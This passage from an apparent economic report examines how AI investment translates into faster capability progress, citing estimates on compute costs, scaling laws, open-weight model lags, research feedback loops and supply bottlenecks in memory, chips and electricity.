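The best evidence is for electricity, and much of it appears in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). Data centers' share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and existing contracts could raise it to 31% by 2034. In West London, where data centers cluster along the M4 motorway, some housing developers learned from 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection. Capacity went to applicants in the order they applied,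 so early applications for data centers delayed later ones for homes.

This displacement is real, but AI can't have caused much of it. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so the data centers that had already filled the West London grid were mostly serving other kinds of computing. Population growth and electrification also added to the shortage. In Virginia, the legislature's audit commission found that data centers were paying the full cost of their electricity service, but forecast that future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs.

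There is good evidence that AI chips are becoming more expensive to rent, but less evidence that other users are being displaced. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Smaller developers and university laboratories rent in the same market, so they get less compute for the same money.

AI may also be reducing the manufacturing capacity available for other electronics. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes. AI chips took 9% of N3 output in 2025, and SemiAnalysis projected that they would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Unless output grows very quickly, makers of phones and laptops would have to use older processes or pay more. Memory chips should show the same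 effect, because manufacturers can use the same factory space to make memory for AI servers or for ordinary computers, though this is inferred from how factories work rather than measured.

Marciniak draws on two earlier studies to show that universities have lost ground in research. Ahmed and Wahed analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities gained share as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities lost it. They blame unequal access to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams were becoming rarer in research that needs a lot of compute, and warned that this could reduce independent scrutiny of influential systems.

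Papers are a poor measure of what people often call a brain drain, because a professor who stays at a university but can't afford chips affects publication statistics in much the same way as one who joins OpenAI. These statistics also don't cover civil servants. Showing that AI companies are emptying universities and governments of experts therefore requires evidence on careers and pay.

The case that AI investment crowds out other business investment rests mostly on assertion. Marciniak argues that capital, engineers and land committed to AI aren't available for anything else at the same time. That is true of any investment, and Marciniak accepts that it doesn't prove the alternatives were better. The 21% share of American capex that Frost and colleagues report is also compatible with every other company investing as much as before. Crowding out depends partly on how the hyperscalers fund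 their capex, which Epoch AI notes now takes up most of their operating profits. Spending from profits competes with other borrowers less directly than borrowing does, though shareholders might otherwise have received that money and invested it elsewhere. If the hyperscalers borrow more to keep capex growing, they are more likely to crowd out other companies in credit markets.

### Open-weight models

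The case against worrying about concentration is that the leading developers can't keep the lead they gain by spending. Some developers publish their models' parameters, also called weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (Epoch AI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on some tasks, including six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

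A lag of months matters commercially. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. Chinese companies make both, and China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If capability rose in proportion to compute, these models should be much further behind.

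But the gap between open and closed models isn't closing. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months and 7 index points, compared with four months and 8 points now. The increase is small enough to be noise, but it doesn't suggest that open models are about to catch up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) acknowledges the strong evidence for recent open models but still predicts that American closed developers will pull clearly ahead. Followers can also train on the leaders' outputs. When they do, a short lag partly reflects how easy it is to copy, so it doesn't show that compute matters little.

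Open weights also spread some kinds of power more than others. A hospital that downloads a model no longer depends on OpenAI's prices or terms, but it still needs chips to run the model and can't train the next one.

### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go further and argue that a lead in compute buys a shrinking advantage even over developers with tiny budgets. They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. Loss falls as compute (*C*) rises, but it can't fall below a floor of about 1.7:

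loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

They then compare a leading developer with a "meek" one, both of which start by spending $1,000 on training. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Both train on the same fixed distribution of human text.
- Each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. Both developers benefit equally.
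- The leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year, while the meek developer's stays at $1,000.

With these numbers, the gap in loss after *t* years is approximately 0.85 × (0.81^*t* − 0.66^*t*). It starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, and then falls. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, but the gap has shrunk to about 0.09. This is because both developers' losses are approaching the floor, which leaves the leader little to gain.

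A user who only wants to run models catches up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the estimates they considered. At that rate, the user can run a model with nine times the effective size each year for the same money, until it matches the best one available.

The assumption about spending looks reasonable in 2026, if a little high. In the model, the leader's compute grows fivefold each year before counting better algorithms, while OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Growth is slower in the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Slower growth doesn't weaken the argument, because a leader whose spending grows more slowly has a smaller advantage.

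The timing is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap keeps widening for about ten years when they use an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, which has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155.

The weakest assumption is that everyone trains on the same human text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, and they train models on data generated by other models. Writing software and finding security flaws have no obvious equivalent to the floor of 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model applies to such training, and they accept that in adversarial settings a competitor with more compute might keep extending its lead.

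Small differences in loss can also matter more than they appear to. If the leader's model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and the meek model 97%, the difference is hardly noticeable on a single step. But on a task with 100 steps, the leader's model finishes without a mistake 37% of the time and the meek model 5%. Gundlach and colleagues find a milder version of this effect in their own model, where the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers. As people give AI longer tasks, the gap in usefulness may therefore stay large while the gap in loss shrinks.

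The results so far are mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared cheap models with the best ones on a standard benchmark, the scores converged. When they grouped models by size, as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap stayed constant or widened. Convergence gets some support from Stanford HAI, which reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. The steady lag of open-weight models is evidence against convergence, but it is not a clean test, because their developers are much richer than the meek developer and a gap in index scores can hold steady while loss converges.

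The leader's spending is also an input to the model, but in practice a lead brings in money that helps fund that spending. RAND, an American research organization, has modelled this kind of feedback between two competing economies to find out when a temporary technological lead becomes a lasting one. Something similar seems to be happening between companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor that had built the data center for its own models.

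OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. The two frontier developers would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If that happened, premise 2 would be far stronger than it is today.

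## How far more money means faster progress

Premise 3 is that concentrating resources in AI development makes it faster. This is ambiguous because it could refer to a large budget or a growing one. In the usual economic models of research, a larger budget puts a developer some months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but steady progress needs a budget that keeps multiplying. A country could therefore spend a record share of its GDP on AI and still see progress slow because that share had stopped rising.

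### From a budget to a better model

A developer's budget first buys computing:

compute bought in a year = spending on compute ÷ price per unit of compute

If a developer doubles its spending in a year when better chips let each dollar buy 1.4 times as much compute, it gets 2.8 times as much as the year before.

An AI company divides its R&D compute between final training runs, which produce the models it releases, and experiments to find better training methods. Experiments use most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024.

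A larger training run improves the model directly. The most common way to measure this comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models on software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that time horizons follow a power law:

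time horizon ∝ (algorithmic efficiency × training compute)^0.45

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to train a model of a given quality, so doubling it halves the number of operations required. Under this law, doubling the training compute lets a model handle tasks that are 37% longer, and increasing it tenfold lets the model handle tasks 2.8 times as long.

Experiments improve models indirectly, by raising algorithmic efficiency. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, uses a very simple rule for research:

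pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^½

If the pace of research grows with the square root of research compute, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The square root is an assumption, but it is plausible that the pace grows less than proportionally, because experiments run in parallel often duplicate each other and researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have seen the results of the last.

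Whitfill and colleagues use a rule from the economist Charles Jones, which adds a second kind of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones:

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × (experimental compute)^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both equal 1, efficiency is proportional to the total experimental compute the developer has ever used. A developer that used the same amount every year might double its efficiency in one year, but the next doubling would take two years and the one after that four.

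### Levels and growth rates

Combining the power law with the Jones rule gives the main result in Whitfill and colleagues. Once research has caught up with the available compute:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of R&D compute

OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which puts *c* close to 1.

Suppose OpenAI doubles its compute once, on top of the growth it had already planned. Its time horizon eventually doubles too. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so the extra money puts OpenAI seven months ahead of schedule. It then stays seven months ahead but doesn't progress any faster than before. A company whose compute quadruples every year would have to increase its compute sixteenfold every year to double its *rate* of progress.

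The AI investment share can't support that kind of growth for long. Suppose that AI spending starts at 2.5% of GDP and doubles every year, as hyperscaler capex roughly did in 2026, while GDP grows by 5% a year in dollar terms. After three years the share is:

2.5% × (2 ÷ 1.05)³ = 17.3%

That is about as much as all private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and offices. After six years, AI spending would exceed GDP.

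Once the share stops rising, spending grows only as fast as the economy. The table below shows how this affects compute if each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, as Gundlach and colleagues assume in their "meek models" paper. The middle rows use the hyperscaler capex forecasts that Al Bayan reports. The last column assumes that *c* is exactly 1.

| Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought | Time for the time horizon to double |
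|---|---|---|
| 100% (2026) | 2.8-fold a year | 8 months |
| 54% (forecast for 2027) | 2.2-fold | 11 months |
| 12% (forecast for 2028) | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| 5% (constant share of GDP) | 1.5-fold | 22 months |

In these forecasts, most of the slowdown happens by 2028, when the share is about 4% and still rising slowly. An analyst who looked only at the share would see record investment and might expect progress to be faster than ever.

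Existing chips and compute diverted from customers could soften the slowdown. Chips bought in earlier years keep running, so the installed stock of compute grows faster than purchases for a while. If spending went straight from doubling every year to growing with GDP, and no chips wore out, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Developers could also move compute from serving customers to research. But frontier R&D already used between a fifth and a quarter of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even devoting all of that compute to research would provide only a one-time four- to fivefold increase, about one year's growth in training compute at recent rates.

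Spending on a single training run could reach its limit sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute for a frontier run already costs about $500 million, and the compute used in such runs has been growing fivefold a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost must rise about 3.6-fold a year for that growth to continue. At that rate, it would pass 1% of United States GDP, the ceiling in Cotra's forecast, in a little over five years.

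Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the value of AI rises super-exponentially as its intelligence rises linearly, and that there was therefore "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) notes that Altman has a clear interest in this conclusion and that his claim about value isn't well defined. More usefully, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) says that compute will keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

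Altman could be right for several years, since AI companies' revenue is still small relative to the economy. But in the longer run, their revenue can't outgrow GDP unless AI makes GDP grow much faster.

### What the capability measures show

Measured progress has been fast and appears to have sped up. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later corrected its method, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

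A small change in the doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching tasks that take a person a month would require about eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at the older rate of one every 218 days, or 2.7 years at one every four months.

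The test tasks are also becoming too short to measure the best models' time horizons. To measure a horizon of 40 hours, testers need many tasks that take people 40 hours or more, and such tasks are expensive to write and time. METR said in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had by then reached that level. So we can't tell from time horizons whether the spending of 2026 sped up progress.

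The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less affected by the limits of any one test. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To estimate how much of that rise compute could explain, Cunningham and colleagues regress models' ECI scores on their training compute. They find that ten times as much compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 9 to 10 points a year.

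If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, and had the same effect as an equal increase in compute, it would add another 7 points. The total of 16 to 17 points is a little more than the 14 that Epoch AI observed. One possible reason is that newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple regression may attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute.

The speed-up does not fit well with the simplest form of premise 3. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so progress seems to have accelerated without faster growth in compute. However, data on training compute since 2024 is scarce, and around that time developers also began to make models use more compute while answering, which measures of training compute do not include.

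### Compute and algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, in a different paper from the one on meek models, found 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at frontier scale. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold a year for the whole process, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

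If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, these figures imply the following split. (Shares are of the combined growth rate in logarithms, so that a year of 4.5-fold growth in compute and 4.5-fold growth in efficiency would count as half each.)

| Source | Growth in efficiency | Share from compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (frontier pretraining) | 2.5-fold a year | 62% | 38% |
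| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining) | 3-fold | 58% | 42% |
| Whitfill and colleagues (whole process) | 3.5-fold | 55% | 45% |
| Ho, 2026 (whole process) | 10-fold | 40% | 60% |

Most of the progress from algorithms, shown in the last column, also costs money, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take most of their R&D compute, and by hiring researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models.

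Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they are worth much. Gundlach and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress at frontier scale than at small scale, where it was only 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(algorithmic efficiency, training compute) × training compute

In this case, efficiency beyond the level of training compute adds nothing. If a developer stopped scaling up compute, new algorithms would raise capability only until efficiency caught up. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the less restrictive explanation that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. If so, developers with flat budgets might look for and find different algorithms.

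How much AI progress depends on spending matters a great deal if spending levels off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the cost of scaling could slow progress only slightly if other sources of progress are strong, but could be a major bottleneck if progress comes from scaling alone.

### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues tested their power law on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so under the power law their time horizons should form a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the team measured Llama's directly but less carefully than METR normally would.

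A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between model families and benchmarks, across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. The line bent slightly at the top, where some of the largest models had too little training data for their size. Correcting for that raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families.

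They then took OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which the press reported in September 2025, and worked out what these implied for time horizons. Compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. As a result:

- Models can do one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend.
- Models can do one-month tasks 80% of the time seven years later than on the old trend.

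Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the bend in the trend line is real, the delays are much longer. AI would then reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes the results little, as halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

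The dates are already doubtful because they start from the seven-month trend, and time horizons have since grown faster. The result about delays is more useful, but it assumes that experimental compute is the only constraint on research, which rules out AI systems speeding up research without extra compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a less pessimistic forecast. It predicts that limits on compute will slow progress somewhat, that more investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss, and that AI research will be substantially automated once time horizons reach tens of hours. The best models' time horizons are now close to that length.

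### Two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues model two ways AI progress could lead to further progress. In the first, better AI helps researchers find better algorithms. In the second, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data.

They ask whether such loops could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs such as human researchers and compute stopped growing. For the first loop, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

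return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

The first number compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so it is about 1. The third, from the regression of ECI on compute, is about 6.5. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point makes research more than about 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

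Nobody has measured that middle number properly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

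At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So a loop that can't sustain itself may still more than double the effect of each extra dollar or researcher from outside, which would make investment more important to the pace of AI.

Different estimates could change the conclusion that the loop is too weak. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the loop would already be strong enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold. Cunningham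 and colleagues also expect the loop to strengthen, because each generation of models seems to help research more than the last.

*Agreements Have a Clock* shows what a strong loop could look like. It assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research becomes ten times as productive per unit of compute while AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts in every scientific field. In this scenario, the transition takes 18 months, with the first half taking 15 months and the second half only three. A regulator that judged the pace from the first year would badly underestimate how fast AI would advance afterward.

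The second loop matters more for a report on investment, but there is much less evidence about it. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition under which it would sustain an acceleration but leave measuring it to future work, partly because they expect loops that run through the whole economy to be slower. Their finding that feedback is still too weak therefore applies only to AI doing AI research.

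AI's effect on the wider economy has been small. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But AI companies' own revenue has roughly tripled every year, and they can spend it on compute long before any change appears in GDP statistics.

A crude calculation suggests that this loop may also be too weak to sustain itself alone. If revenue triples in a year when the ECI rises by 14 points, it grows about 8% per point. The budget for training compute would have to grow about 15% per point for the loop to sustain itself, so its strength is about 0.5. But the strengths of the loops add up, so loops that are too weak separately may be strong enough together. Adding 0.56 for AI doing research brings the total slightly above 1, even without counting the revenue that pays for more experiments.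 Both estimates are probably too high, since workers overstate how much AI helps them and much of the revenue growth comes from customers adopting AI that already exists.

Investors complicate the second loop because AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside money. Their budgets therefore depend largely on what investors expect AI to earn, so investment can run far ahead of revenue or fall sharply while the models are still improving.

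### How much would be optimal?

Some economists have approached the subject from the other direction and calculated how much a society should invest in AI. Their answers differ enormously.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a chain like the one above. Investment buys compute and research, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses the investment that maximizes people's consumption over time. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses DICE-AI, which adds an AI sector to a well-known model of the economy and climate change. The paper compares AI that matters about as much as earlier information technology with AI that matters as much as an industrial revolution.

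| Model | Optimal AI investment (share of world output) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | 24% | 2025 |
| GATE, with uncertainty and benefits that investors can't capture | About 15% | 2025 |
| DICE-AI, modest AI | 3.3% to 3.7% | 2100 |
| DICE-AI, transformative AI | 5.1% to 12.7% | 2100 |
| Actual investment (Goldman Sachs) | 0.9% | 2026 |

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains why GATE's figure is so high. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every job would capture much of that value, so bringing full automation forward by even a year could justify spending trillions. The model's default settings therefore call for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025. Allowing for benefits that investors can't capture barely changes this, but adding a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks brings the share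 down to 15%.

DICE-AI gives lower figures because it assumes much less powerful AI. Even in its transformative case, income per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI. By contrast, GATE predicted 23% growth in world output in 2027 under its default settings, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The higher DICE-AI figure in each range assumes policies that keep global warming below 2°C. These policies raise the optimal investment in AI because climate damage would otherwise reduce its returns, so regulation does not necessarily discourage investment.

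None of these figures makes a good target. Epoch AI itself describes GATE's immediate shift of resources into AI as unrealistic, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap between the model and actual investment is so wide. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists data shortages and competition between AI companies among the model's omissions. On its default settings, GATE implies that the world invests less than a twentieth of what it should, but accounting for competition could reverse that conclusion. The Bank for International Settlements working paper on the investment race, which models competition but not full automation, estimated that companies invest at least 1.5 times as much as would be best for society.

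Potlogea and Ho accept that the case for more investment must be weighed against the harm AI development may do to others. GATE lets users cap the size of training runs to simulate regulation, but its planner gains nothing from the cap because the model doesn't include accidents or misuse that slower development could prevent.

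## What stops money from buying speed

The world's chip factories could not have turned the $25 trillion that GATE called for in 2025 into chips. They are struggling to keep up even with the much smaller sums that companies actually spend. An absorption limit is a bottleneck that causes extra spending to raise prices or lengthen waits instead of adding capacity. Premise 3 depends on how tight these limits are, because a developer can train a better model with more chips, but not by paying more for the same number of them.

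### More servers or dearer ones

Spending equals price times quantity, so we can split any increase in spending into those two parts. TrendForce values the AI servers (computers that hold AI chips) sold worldwide at $479 billion in 2026 and about $920 billion in 2027, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元 AI 伺服器產值年增90%*. It expects the number of servers to rise by about 36%. That gives:

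920 ÷ 479 = 1.92 = 1.36 (more servers) × 1.41 (higher average price)

At 2026 prices, the extra servers would cost $172 billion. The other $269 billion of the increase, or 61%, comes from the higher price. Gartner, another research firm, forecasts a similar rise of 81% and attributes part of it to rising memory prices, which it calls "memflation" (Business Standard).

The split depends heavily on how analysts count servers. The Taiwanese institute MIC expects 17.8% more AI servers in 2027, as Lee reports in *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026). Investment analysts cited in 聯合新聞網's *AI 伺服器 2027需求續強 法人估全球出貨量年增24%* count each tray in a rack separately and expect 77% more. The table combines each count with TrendForce's spending figures.

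| Who counted | Growth in units | Implied rise in price per unit | Share of extra spending due to more units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 17.8% | 63% | 19% |
| TrendForce | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| Investment analysts (trays) | 77% | 9% | 84% |

MIC and the investment analysts almost agree about 2027, at 5.4 million and 5.5 million units, but their growth rates imply 4.6 million and 3.1 million for 2026. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how many machines companies are buying now.

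More expensive servers may also be more powerful. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. For that to hold in 2027, TrendForce's figures imply that the average server would have to do about twice as much computing as the average 2026 server. If it does only 1.5 times as much, a dollar will buy 6% more compute than it did in 2026.

Recent server sales suggest that price matters a great deal. Telecompaper's *Global server spend up 52% to record USD 166 bln in Q2* reports that revenue from servers of all kinds was 52% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, because both volumes and prices rose. The research firm DIGITIMES expects server shipments to rise by only 14.2% in 2026. If that rate also held in the second quarter, the average server cost a third more than a year earlier, though some of that increase reflects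 a shift from ordinary servers to AI servers.

Capex forecasts can rise for the same reason. TrendForce attributed the increase in its 2027 forecast to higher server prices, higher quotes for scarce components, and suppliers now wanting payment in advance, none of which means that the companies will get more machines.

### Memory and processors

Memory is probably the tightest limit now. An AI chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them, so it sits idle if the memory is too small or too slow. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The credit rating agency Moody's says customers have already booked almost all the memory for AI systems for 2027 and 2028, according to *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* on the Italian site Key4biz. A company that decides today to double its order may have to outbid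 a rival or wait two years.

The price of DRAM, the working memory in nearly all computers, has more than doubled since the end of 2025 (DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026)). Manufacturers have moved capacity to memory for AI because it is more profitable, leaving too little standard DRAM for other buyers. The price increase is better evidence of crowding out than AI's large share of a resource, because buyers of ordinary computers are paying more for the same part.

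TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that memory and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capex grows by half. For every $100 of capex in 2026, spending on memory and flash storage would rise from $47 to $102 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48.

A 68% share for memory is hard to believe. On TrendForce's later forecast of $1.5 trillion in capex, 68% would be about $1 trillion, but TrendForce values all the world's servers in 2027 at only about $1.1 trillion. That would leave almost nothing for processors. Memory is certainly taking a growing share of budgets, but the true share is probably well below 68%.

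Factories for advanced processors are also full. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：預估2027年 Server CPU 出貨年增破40%* reports that tight capacity at TSMC has limited how many extra orders the chip designer AMD can fill, while Intel can't make enough in its own factories. Many of these orders are for CPUs, general-purpose processors that run alongside AI chips. Servers used to need about one CPU for every eight AI chips, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, are pushing the ratio towards one to two or even one to one, which has made CPUs scarce too.

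New chip factories usually take two years or more to build and equip, so orders placed in 2026 add little to supply in 2027. Manufacturers also have to consider whether demand will last, since memory prices have collapsed after earlier expansions.

The shortages have already held back deliveries. Tu (2026), in *Global server demand is set to stay strong through 2027*, reported in July that delivery times were lengthening. DIGITIMES had expected server shipments to rise in the third quarter, but then found that they fell by 0.8% because CPUs, memory and the boards that connect chips were in short supply (聯合新聞網's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8% 第4季Arm架構新機放量*). DIGITIMES expects growth to resume at 5.5% in the fourth quarter.

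Microsoft had forecast $50 billion of capital expenditure and finance leases for the quarter, but the total came to $45.2 billion because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity (聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*).

### Electricity and construction

A grid connection can take years in Northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Moody's, cited in Key4biz. Developers are limited mainly by this wait rather than by price, because electrical equipment is a small part of a data center's cost. In the $8.2 billion campus Van Nieuwerburgh describes, the additional power infrastructure costs $0.4 billion, so doubling that cost would raise the total by only about 5%.

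Waiting can cost more than that. The same campus has $5.6 billion of computing equipment. If the equipment stays useful for five years, each year it sits without power wastes about $1.1 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for expensive private power if it comes sooner, and several American projects are trying to build their own power plants.

This makes electricity less of a constraint than the ten-year waits suggest. Companies can also build data centers where power is available, since a developer in San Francisco can train a model on chips in another state. But companies can add private generation only as fast as manufacturers can deliver the generators, and a company that moves to a less crowded grid may find that others are moving there too.

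There is less evidence that construction labor is holding AI back. UBS estimates that employment in the construction industries that support data centers grew by nearly 3% in a year (The Tribune), while hyperscalers' capital spending roughly doubled. Most of the extra money buys equipment, and builders can move to data centers from other projects without changing the total number employed, so the gap between the two growth rates doesn't necessarily mean there is a severe shortage of workers.

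Specialists are hard to replace. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so for a while higher wages mostly move existing electricians from one site to another. Still, Moody's attributes the delays and cost overruns it predicts for American data centers to shortages of chips and power (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026)).

### The price of haste

Even if every part were available, building faster would cost more per unit. Economists call the extra expense of changing capacity quickly an adjustment cost, and often assume it rises with the square of the speed. Suppose a company that builds one gigawatt of data centers in a year spends an extra $4 billion on overtime, rushed deliveries and mistakes. Building two gigawatts in a year would then cost an extra $16 billion, compared with $8 billion if the company spread the work over two years.

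Some things also turn out worse when people rush them, however much they spend. The management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool called this "time compression diseconomies" in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989). In one of their examples, a business student may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year course, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

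AI research has the same problem. Imagine that one round of experiments takes ten weeks. Six are computation, which more chips can speed up, and four are time for researchers to interpret the results, fix bugs and decide what to try next. Ten times as many chips would cut the round to 4.6 weeks:

speed-up = 10 ÷ (4 + 6 ÷ 10) = 2.2

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six of which more chips can shorten and four of which are a fixed delay. Even unlimited chips would make it at most 2.5 times as fast. These figures are invented, but any fixed delay creates a ceiling of this kind. The square-root rule in *Agreements Have a Clock* has no such ceiling, and under it ten times the compute would make research 3.2 times as fast.

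Better AI could raise the ceiling by shortening the four weeks, because it can read results and fix bugs faster than people. That would strengthen the research loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model. But some waits would remain. Testers who time a skilled person on a one-month task have to wait a month for the result, and developers may have to wait much longer to learn how people misuse a new model.

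### When capex exceeds cash flow

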